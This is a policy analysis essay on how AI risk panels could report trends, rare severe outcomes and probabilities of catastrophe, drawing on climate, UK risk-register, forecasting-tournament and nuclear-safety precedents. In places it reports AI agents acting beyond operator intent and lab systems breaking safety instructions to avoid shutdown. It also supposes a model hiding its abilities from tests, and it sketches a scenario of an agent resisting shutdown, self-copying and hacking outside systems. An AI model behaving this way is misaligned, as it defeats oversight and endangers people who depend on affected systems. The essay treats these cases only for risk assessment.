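Extrapolating a trend is quick and easy to check, but small assumptions have large effects. In the "progress accelerates" scenario, each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30% speed-up, in 2034 with a 3% speed-up, and in 2037 with none.

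A panel can make a trend more useful by stating in advance what would show that it has ended. Such a statement might read as follows, with an invented threshold:

> In May 2026, the best model completed 3.1-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. If this task length keeps doubling every 131 days, it will reach about 21 hours in May 2027. If the doubling time returns to seven months, it will reach about 10 hours. We will consider both trends broken if no model has passed six hours by then.

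The panel also has to plan for the test becoming too easy to measure further progress before the trend ends. METR's set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Once every leading model gets nearly everything right on a benchmark, scores will plateau even if the models are still improving. Errors in FrontierMath's answer key would also make scores level off below 100%, because correct answers to the affected problems would be marked wrong. A break condition should therefore apply only while the test still contains tasks that the best models fail.

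#### Early signs

Bengio and colleagues sensibly advise governments to monitor real-world tests, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of new kinds of capability. But they don't say which results would point to which scenario, and a result helps distinguish between scenarios only to the extent that it is more likely in one than in another.

Suppose a panel gives "progress continues" a 30% probability and "progress accelerates" 5%, so the first is six times as likely. It then picks a sign that has a 10% chance of appearing within a year if progress continues and a 60% chance if it accelerates. If the sign appears within that year, the two scenarios become equally likely. Rising benchmark scores would be a poor sign because they are nearly certain in both scenarios. Success on month-long research projects looks much better, since it was the condition that brought experts and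 superforecasters closer together in METR's pilot study on faster AI research.

It is slow to tell the OECD paths apart by task length alone. After 21 months, task length would have grown about fivefold if progress slowed, eightfold if it continued and elevenfold if it accelerated. Measurements may be off by a factor of two in either direction, so a government could wait almost two years and still not know which path AI progress was following. The government needs several signs, including some from outside software tests, such as company spending on data centres and whether AI systems can learn new skills after release. The panel can publish the list with a date for checking each sign, and update the odds of its scenarios when the results come in.

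## Describing unlikely outcomes with very severe effects

Some of the outcomes that worry governments most have a chance of perhaps 1% or 0.1%, and these tend to appear in a report's chapters but not in its summary. A forecast that gives only the middle half of experts' answers, or even a 90% range, leaves out everything outside that range. Assessors usually give a low grade to evidence about an event that has never happened, so writers tend to cut the finding from the summary. A minister who does see "low confidence" may take it to mean "low probability".

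A 90% range can omit the outcome that accounts for most of the expected loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a panel expects AI failures to cost a country 100 million on average over the next five years, with a 90% range of 20 to 300 million. It also sees a separate 0.2% chance of a single failure that would cost 100 billion. That failure adds 200 million to the expected loss (0.002 × 100 billion), so two thirds of the total comes from an outcome outside the range. A measure that costs 10 million and halves the chance of this failure would save 100 million on average. It would break even at a true chance of 0.02%, so the panel could have overestimated the chance by up to a factor of ten without changing the decision.

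The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms apply the same principle when they admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. A panel can use this principle to decide what to include in its report, but not how much a government should spend.

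### Storylines and sea level in climate reports

Climate scientists have the most practice at describing unlikely outcomes with very severe effects. In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected that with very high emissions, the sea was "likely" to rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. On the panel's scale, "likely" leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside the range. The panel added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out", and gave these figures low confidence.

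The IPCC attributed the gap between its sea level projections to "deep uncertainty", which means that experts can't agree on how to model a problem or on the probabilities. Here they disagree about how fast the Antarctic ice sheet could break up. The IPCC described a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" in which floating ice shelves disintegrate early, the ice behind them flows or collapses into the sea, and Greenland melts faster than expected. Together these could add more than a metre to sea level rise by 2100. A storyline is a physically consistent chain of events, so the IPCC could explain what would drive it without having to say how probable it is.

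The IPCC also drew the storyline as a dashed line on the sea-level chart in its summary for policymakers, so that anyone who looks only at the chart sees both the likely range and the high-end case. A town replacing a beach car park can plan for the likely range, while the engineers of a coastal nuclear power station need to know about the high-end case. London's flood planners had already used both kinds of estimate. They planned for about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise, checked that they could extend the defences to cope with 2.7 metres, and chose what to measure so they would know when to switch plans.

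The drawback is that readers can still mistake a low-confidence number for a prediction, as some newspapers have with "2 metres by 2100". But a vaguer statement would have been useless to the engineers.

### Reasonable worst cases in the UK register

The British government attaches a probability to each severe event it plans for. Its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for every risk. Official guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published requires this scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and supported by data, intelligence or precedent. The same rule applies to every risk so that officials don't compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

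The scenarios in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) show the worst plausible form of a risk, after officials have discounted "highly unlikely variations". They are not predictions. Officials then estimate the chance that a scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts.

| Score | Chance of the scenario | Term on the intelligence yardstick |
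|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | "Unlikely" and everything above it |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Remote chance |

These bands suit severe events better than the likelihood scales that most panels use. British intelligence analysts would call both a 4% risk and a 0.1% risk a "remote chance", but they are two bands apart in the register. An AI panel could borrow the lower bands.

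The method has two weaknesses. It discounts the highly unlikely variations, which are the outcomes an extreme-risk assessment is supposed to cover, and its single worst case can lead planners to focus on one mechanism. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) acknowledges that the pandemic scenario before Covid-19 was based on influenza. Officials had ranked a pandemic near the top of their list but planned for the wrong disease, and they now plan for all five routes by which diseases spread. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic, including one from an unknown pathogen, at 5–25%.

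AI has no score of its own in the register, whose latest edition came out on 14 July 2026. The register covers "acute" risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and considers it in the register only where it affects an acute risk such as a cyberattack. The main entry on AI is in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which gives no probabilities because officials consider them less useful for slow, systemic problems. Its four pages on AI cover biased outputs, disinformation, jobs and crime, and mention that AI might help design biological weapons, but don't mention loss of control.

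In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister said that AI is classed as a chronic risk and that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios.

Events have since made it hard to defend labelling AI a chronic rather than an acute risk. In September, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute. In October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than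 the emergencies governments are used to.

Officials already score the likelihood of terrorist attacks, for which past frequencies are a poor guide, by judging the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. These correspond closely to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*'s three factors of behaviour, capability and deployment. Officials who think they have no basis for giving an AI outcome a probability could use these factors to estimate one.

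### When the reasoning may be wrong

Sometimes a report gives a severe outcome such a tiny probability that it seems safe to forget. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why readers should hesitate. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has really calculated the risk *if the argument is sound*. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is

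P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument behind the calculation is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%.

- Sound argument: 0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ one in a billion
- Flawed argument: 0.01 × 0.001 = one in 100,000

The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the expert's figure. Nearly all of the total comes from the chance that the expert made a mistake.

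One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic estimate of how often scientific work contains a serious mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in top journals. Physicists also make mistakes, even when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

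Price recalls that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Space Shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers thought it was nearer one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might create matter that would destroy the Earth. One safety study put that risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions, and nobody would be around to observe a universe in which the Earth hadn't. Two researchers noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so finding a flaw doesn't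 always mean that the risk is higher than estimated.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses how a court should treat probability estimates for very unlikely but severe outcomes. It quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

One objection is that extra uncertainty could lower a risk as easily as raise it. That's true of a 30% estimate, but almost any correction to one in a billion will be upwards. Another is that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world. Price discusses a similar worry, "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody invents a disaster huge enough to justify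 any precaution. He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the worry for AI in general but not for every AI disaster somebody might describe, so a panel should still require a plausible mechanism for each one.

The most serious objection is that the 1% risk given a flawed argument is itself a guess. If that risk were one in a million, the total would be two in a billion, but if it were 10%, the total would be one in 10,000, which is 50,000 times higher. A reader who finds a flaw in an argument also has no particular reason to assume 1%, and should go back to whatever they would have believed without the argument, which for a pencil is a risk of practically zero.

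Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this figure should be. The formula therefore can't produce a trustworthy estimate, but it shows that one in a billion isn't trustworthy either, and it shows what the experts still have to defend. The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If each argument independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and with the same 1% the total drops to about one in 90 million. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider by giving three separate reasons why black holes would do no harm.

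Accounting for the chance that an analysis is wrong changes little when its estimate is already 5% or 10%, as many are for AI catastrophe, but it can greatly raise a very low estimate. Suppose a company estimates from its tests that its model has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping control. If there is a 5% chance that the model recognised the tests and hid its abilities, and a 2% chance of escape if it did, the overall chance of escape is about 0.11%, eleven times the company's figure.

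### "Cannot rule out" and "no scientific guarantees"

Writers who don't want to give a tiny probability often write instead that they can't rule out the outcome. How useful this is depends on the surrounding text.

| Wording | Evidence reported | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers in 2025 "could not rule out" that models would help novices make biological weapons | Tests before release | How much the models would help, and how many people would try |
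| The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*: nobody can rule out dangerous capabilities within several years if progress is extremely rapid | Mixed trends in what AI systems can do | The chance of such rapid progress, and of harm if it comes |
| The UN panel, July 2026: "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions | Cases in which they already have | How often this happens in ordinary use, and how much harm it does |
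| The IPCC, 2021: a sea-level rise near 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" | Models of ice-sheet collapse | The probability |

The developers' wording works well in its original setting. Anthropic had promised stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially help a novice make such weapons, and in May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In one trial, people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people who had only the internet. In this setting, "could not rule out" means that a model failed to pass a particular test, and the developer bases a decision on that result. Bengio and colleagues report the developers' results in a sentence, sometimes with "could not exclude" instead, but omit the test and the threshold. An official can't tell from that sentence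 whether the models came close to the threshold or the tests were too weak to show anything.

The UN phrase has the opposite problem, because it makes the evidence sound weaker than it is. In the same sentence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that cases of agents violating instructions are accumulating, and it then describes laboratory systems that broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Readers who know that violations have already happened learn little from being told that there is no guarantee against them. "AI agents sometimes violate their instructions, and we don't know how often" would have been clearer and stronger.

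At the launch of the panel's report, co-chair Bengio said that science can't guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The report's own sentence was narrower and was about instructions. UN News' *'The science is here'* printed Bengio's remark as a personal statement and listed the report's sentence separately. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) instead presented the remark as a "startling conclusion" of the report, and so attributed one co-chair's statement to 40 scientists.

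The headline had some basis, since the panel writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But the panel attached no probability to that judgement and gave journalists no careful sentence about catastrophe to quote. A panel should expect reporters to look for such a sentence and should write one before the launch.

### A template for a severe outcome

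A panel can replace "cannot rule out" with a short account of how the outcome would come about. In it, the panel names a specific event, describes the mechanism, and lists the conditions that must all hold, with the evidence for each. The panel then says what would raise or lower concern.

One unlikely outcome with very severe effects would be an AI agent that, before 2031, keeps running for 30 days despite its developer's efforts to stop it and disrupts an essential service for a million people.

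In one scenario, an AI agent working on a long task treats being shut down as an obstacle. It breaks into outside computers, copies itself there and continues the task, damaging systems that other people depend on.

| Condition | Evidence by late 2026 | Sign to watch for | What would lower concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can break into well-defended systems | Agents breached Hugging Face | Longer hacking tasks, which had doubled in length every five months | Leading models fail in unannounced trials against real defences |
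| It acts against its operators' intentions | Laboratory cases, and the incidents that Narayan described | A rising rate of incidents per million tasks | The rate falls, including where agents can't tell that they are being watched |
| It can obtain computing power and keep it | In early 2026, models could not reliably pass cloud providers' identity checks | An agent passes the checks without help | Providers catch every test agent in repeated drills |
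| People fail to stop it in time | They halted the Hugging Face incident, but Britain began planning for such incidents only in October | Agents run unnoticed for longer | Responders shut down a test agent within hours |

A minister can see from the table that the third condition has the weakest evidence, and that cloud providers are the people to talk to. The last column matters as much as the others because, if a panel can't name any finding that would lower its concern, readers may reasonably suspect that no evidence would. The panel should write two or three such accounts with different mechanisms, to avoid repeating the influenza mistake. One of them should follow a slow route with no dramatic escape.

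### The risk of a vivid story

A detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another gave a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* US-Soviet relations would be suspended. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it also requires relations to be suspended, but the invasion provided a reason for the suspension. AI researchers made the same error in the 2023 survey, where their median answer was twice as high when the question mentioned a cause of extinction.

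This is a drawback of the template, but if panels leave the story out, readers will get their stories from films and newspapers, which don't list conditions. It is better to keep the story and use the conditions to counteract its effect. If members give the four conditions in the table probabilities of 60%, 30%, 20% and 25%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of all four is 0.9%, although no single condition sounds far-fetched. Even if the panel doesn't publish these figures, members can multiply them privately to check that the story hasn't led them to overestimate the probability.

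Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario covers only one route to the outcome. With five independent routes of 0.9% each, the chance of at least one is 4.4%. Members should therefore also estimate the probability of the outcome as a whole, without assuming a particular scenario, and look for the reason if the two estimates are inconsistent.

A panel can also word its account so that the detail is less likely to inflate readers' estimates of the likelihood. It can state the likelihood first, leave out invented names and dialogue, and describe in equal detail how people would most probably stop the agent at each step. It can test the result with little effort by giving the full account to a dozen officials and a one-sentence version to another dozen, then asking both groups how likely the outcome is. If the first group's answers are much higher than the second's and further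 from the panel's own estimate, the panel needs to shorten the account.

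## Deciding whether to publish a probability of catastrophe

After its members have privately estimated the probability of a catastrophe, a panel still has to decide whether to publish the figure. Neither the *International AI Safety Report* nor the UN panel has published one. The argument about whether they should is often muddled because "the probability of an AI catastrophe" doesn't specify which event, by when, in whose judgement, or under what policies.

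### What the number would refer to

Two probabilities that a newspaper could each call "the risk of an AI disaster" can differ several-fold because they refer to different events. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 0.38% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined by the organisers as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

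Public estimates by individuals are even harder to compare. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate above 10% for human extinction within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that he put the chance at 10% to 20% within 30 years. If the yearly risk is steady, 10% over ten years becomes 27% over 30 (1 − 0.9³), which is above Hinton's range. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her figure was only 15%, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recount in *AI Existential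 Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. A panel that quotes an individual's estimate should give the name, the date and the event.

As with scenarios, a government needs a separate probability for each policy it could choose. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 8% if governments adopt no new rules and 2% if they do, and thinks both cases are equally likely. Its overall estimate of 5% would mislead a government that is deciding whether to adopt the rules.

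"No new rules" is hard to define. A forecaster can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth while ignoring anything people might do to deflect it. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI has no such baseline, since even without new rules companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. A panel can still set a baseline by asking its members to assume the laws in force on a given date and the safeguards that companies have already announced. That baseline is somewhat arbitrary, but everybody would be answering the same question, so the reader goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

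### The case for printing a number

People who want panels to publish probabilities point out that everyone makes forecasts anyway. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) asks by how much. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, so she has a stake in the answer. Officials who aren't given a figure will supply their own, and the experiments on likelihood words found that these can differ widely.

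Hickman's best example is the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine. An official following the news could read in *Foreign Policy* that Russia probably wouldn't invade, hear President Biden call an invasion a "distinct possibility", and then read on Al Jazeera that Russia would not invade. Forecasters on Metaculus put the probability of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion came on 24 February. Those figures made it easy to see how fast concern was rising. The example supports using numbers to communicate risk, but it tells us little about whether anyone can forecast extinction, because the invasion question resolved within weeks and wars have many precedents.

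Stating probabilities as numbers also lets readers find mistakes they would miss in words. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in 1,000 if that happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in 1,000 contributes one in 100,000 by itself, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman doesn't mention this error, but it helps her case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had written "negligible", "unlikely" and "more concerned".

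Another argument is that governments have to compare AI with other dangers. The tournament's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI (4% against 2.13%). But when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave AI the largest share, perhaps because they thought it had received too little money so far. A finance ministry would need to know both how likely forecasters think each risk is and where they would spend more money.

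Some public bodies already express uncertainty in numbers by default. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) tells its experts to quantify the combined uncertainty in an assessment, while accepting that they can't quantify every source of it. Its scientific committee wants them to apply the guidance without exception. In its advice on wording, EFSA asks them to describe some of the evidence before they give a probability, and to state exactly what the probability refers to.

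Food safety experts usually have measurements to start from, such as animal studies of a chemical, so their practice doesn't show that an AI panel could put a probability on extinction. A panel that adopted EFSA's rule would still have to give a reason for each number it left out.

### What happened when forecasters tried

The 2022 tournament is the most thorough attempt so far to collect probabilities of catastrophe. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers made forecasts, first alone and then in teams. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the results as a guide to policy but agree that the organisers ran the tournament well.

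The organisers needed a way to reward accuracy on questions about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback comes so slowly. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers therefore paid participants for correctly predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also offered prizes for persuasive explanations. Reciprocal scoring gives participants a reason to think hard, but it rewards them for predicting the group's answers, which may be wrong.

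The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the figures for AI alone.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. The middle half of their estimates of the probability of extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

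Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when their forecasts would not be tested against a result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

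The format may partly explain the result. Participants later complained of slow written exchanges, hasty notes and teammates known only by anonymous usernames. But Rosenberg and colleagues used video calls in their smaller project and got the same result, so poor communication can't be the whole explanation.

The 3% is hard to interpret because of who took part and who dropped out. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement has long treated AI as a priority. According to a comment under the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks.

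How a question is asked can affect the answers even more than who is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about one in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, because most of them already had views, and on superforecasters, because they are used to odds. This is plausible, but the tournament's briefing material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, and nobody knows what the experts would have answered without it.

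#### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025 the organisers could check some of the forecasts, including four on AI. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
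| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better on all four, but the data don't support trusting their 3% for extinction more than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, the accuracy of the tournament's forecasters had almost no correlation with how worried they were about risks by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Neither rule helps with a catastrophe, because the first would put its probability at zero until the day it happened, and there is no trend for the second to extend.

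### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a unique event can have a probability, but they object to governments acting on current estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that if it relies on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply that justification. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden many companies and researchers because of a danger that may never arise.

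They then consider three possible justifications. One is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

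A probability can also be calculated from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No such theory exists for AI, because the outcome depends on inventions and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend only with a good track record. Nobody has a track record on extinctions, and being good at forecasting elections doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinctions. Track records are also a poor way to detect forecasters who overestimate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who each forecast a different set of events. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under the Brier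 score, they would need to make roughly a trillion forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of scoring better.

The figure of a trillion is correct under their assumptions, but a different test would need far fewer questions. When two people forecast different events, luck outweighs a tiny difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, and only events with a true chance below 1%, a rough calculation suggests that about 800 questions would be enough. The test could use earthquakes, bank failures and aircraft accidents. It would show who is good at forecasting rare events in general, but not who is right about AI.

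Averaging many forecasts doesn't help either if the forecasters share a bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the bias is upwards. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty if an event happens after a forecaster called it impossible, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to err on the high side. Now that the tournament's medians are public, later forecasters may also copy them.

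Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside why forecasts might be too low, on the grounds that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. This is a judgement about which error is worse, of the kind Richard Rudner described. Someone who fears false reassurance more than needless restriction would put the burden on those who oppose restrictions. Another reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it.

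Their last worry is that when so many lives are at stake, a guessed probability can seem to justify almost any government action, including a halt to AI development. A 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity means 8 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance still means 80,000. A proper calculation would also include how much a halt would reduce the risk and what losses it would cause, but those figures would be guesses too.

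Developments since 2024 have weakened one part of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if officials relied on any of the estimates, they should prefer those of forecasting specialists to those of AI experts. The superforecasters' poor results on AI make that preference hard to defend. However, the lack of any link between short-run accuracy and views on extinction is what the essay's argument would lead us to expect.

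They want every forecast to come with a clear account of the evidence and the process behind it, but they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. They also welcome forecasts of nearer events, such as effects on jobs. They advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because a government also has to know whether those policies would be enough if the risk is high.

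### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators had this argument 50 years ago. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of the risk of serious reactor accidents. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study.

Too few serious accidents had happened to estimate their probability from past frequency, so the analysts calculated it from the probabilities of the smaller failures that could lead to one. They drew *event trees*, which start from a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. They also drew *fault trees*, which work backwards from the failure of a system to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. They took many of the figures from records of how often pumps and valves fail.

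Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the core overheats only if two pumps then fail, each with a chance of one in 100. If the failures are independent, the core overheats once in 10 million years. Now suppose both pumps stand in a room that floods in one burst out of 1,000. The total rises to about one in 900,000, which is 11 times higher, although neither pump has become less reliable. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. (An AI developer that uses two copies of one model to monitor an agent has the same problem.)

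The press release announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It put the chance of a reactor accident killing someone living nearby at one in five billion per year. After Congressman Morris Udall complained, especially about the executive summary, the commission appointed seven reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety.

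Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The analysts had made some pessimistic assumptions and ignored operators' ability to improvise, but they had also handled common-cause failures badly and dismissed fires and earthquakes too easily. The reviewers were certain that the error bands were too narrow but couldn't say by how much. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts couldn't check them properly. The study's executive summary, which policymakers and the public read far more than any other part, played down both the uncertainties and the consequences of an accident. Harold Lewis, who led the review, repeated on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he had no reason to think the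 risk was overstated or understated.

In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. It also told Congress, in a policy statement sent by its chairman (Hendrie, 1979), that it no longer regarded the estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the figures to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision. Anyone who asked for the study would also get the review.

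Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The study's central estimate for a core melt had been about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. American commercial reactors had by then run for a total of roughly 400 years, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of such an accident in that time. One accident can't prove an estimate wrong, but this one fits the reviewers' complaint about the error bands.

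The accident at Three Mile Island also revived the method. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research neglected these problems. The commission had publicized the study's estimate of total risk, which was its least reliable result, and made too little use of its ranking of causes, which was more reliable. A 1995 policy, quoted in NRC's *Nuclear Materials Safety Research*, calls for more use of such analysis "in all regulatory matters" as far as methods and data allow.

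An AI panel can copy the trees but can't yet fill in most of the numbers, because nobody has AI data comparable to the pump records. For example, nobody knows how often a monitor misses an agent that is hiding what it does. Where data are lacking, Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to still map the routes to an accident, state the limits of their knowledge, and give bounds without feeling pressure to go further. Compulsory incident reports could supply some of the missing rates within a few years.

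### Options between one number and none

A panel doesn't have to choose between a single agreed probability and silence. The table compares five other options.

| Option | Enough for | Not enough for |
|---|---|---|
| A range for each named group | Deciding how much attention the risk deserves | Choosing between particular measures |
| Probabilities of nearer steps | Emergency plans, monitoring and research | Judging the total risk |
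| Conditional probabilities | Choosing between policies | Judging how likely the conditions are |
| Bounds only | Measures that pay off even at the lower bound | Expensive measures that pay off only higher up |
| A separate annex | Publishing figures that some members won't sign | Giving the figures the panel's authority |

*Bounds* are the easiest to agree on. Suppose all panel members accept that the chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster by 2050 is between 0.01% and 20%. A measure that halves the chance is worth at least 50 million dollars (half of 0.01% of a trillion), so a government can pay 20 million for it without asking the panel for a narrower estimate. If the measure costs 10 billion, it breaks even at a 2% chance. Because 2% is within the bounds, the government needs a better estimate or some other reason to act.

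*Conditional probabilities* can show what forecasters disagree about. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who answered had given a median probability of 0.225% for extinction by 2100, and the AI experts 2%. When the organisers told them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. The ratio between the groups fell from about nine to six, so part of their disagreement was about whether such systems will exist, but most was about what would follow. The most useful conditions for a government are its own choices, as in the example of 8% without new rules and 2% with them. A panel that can't agree on either figure may still agree that the rules would cut the risk by at least half.

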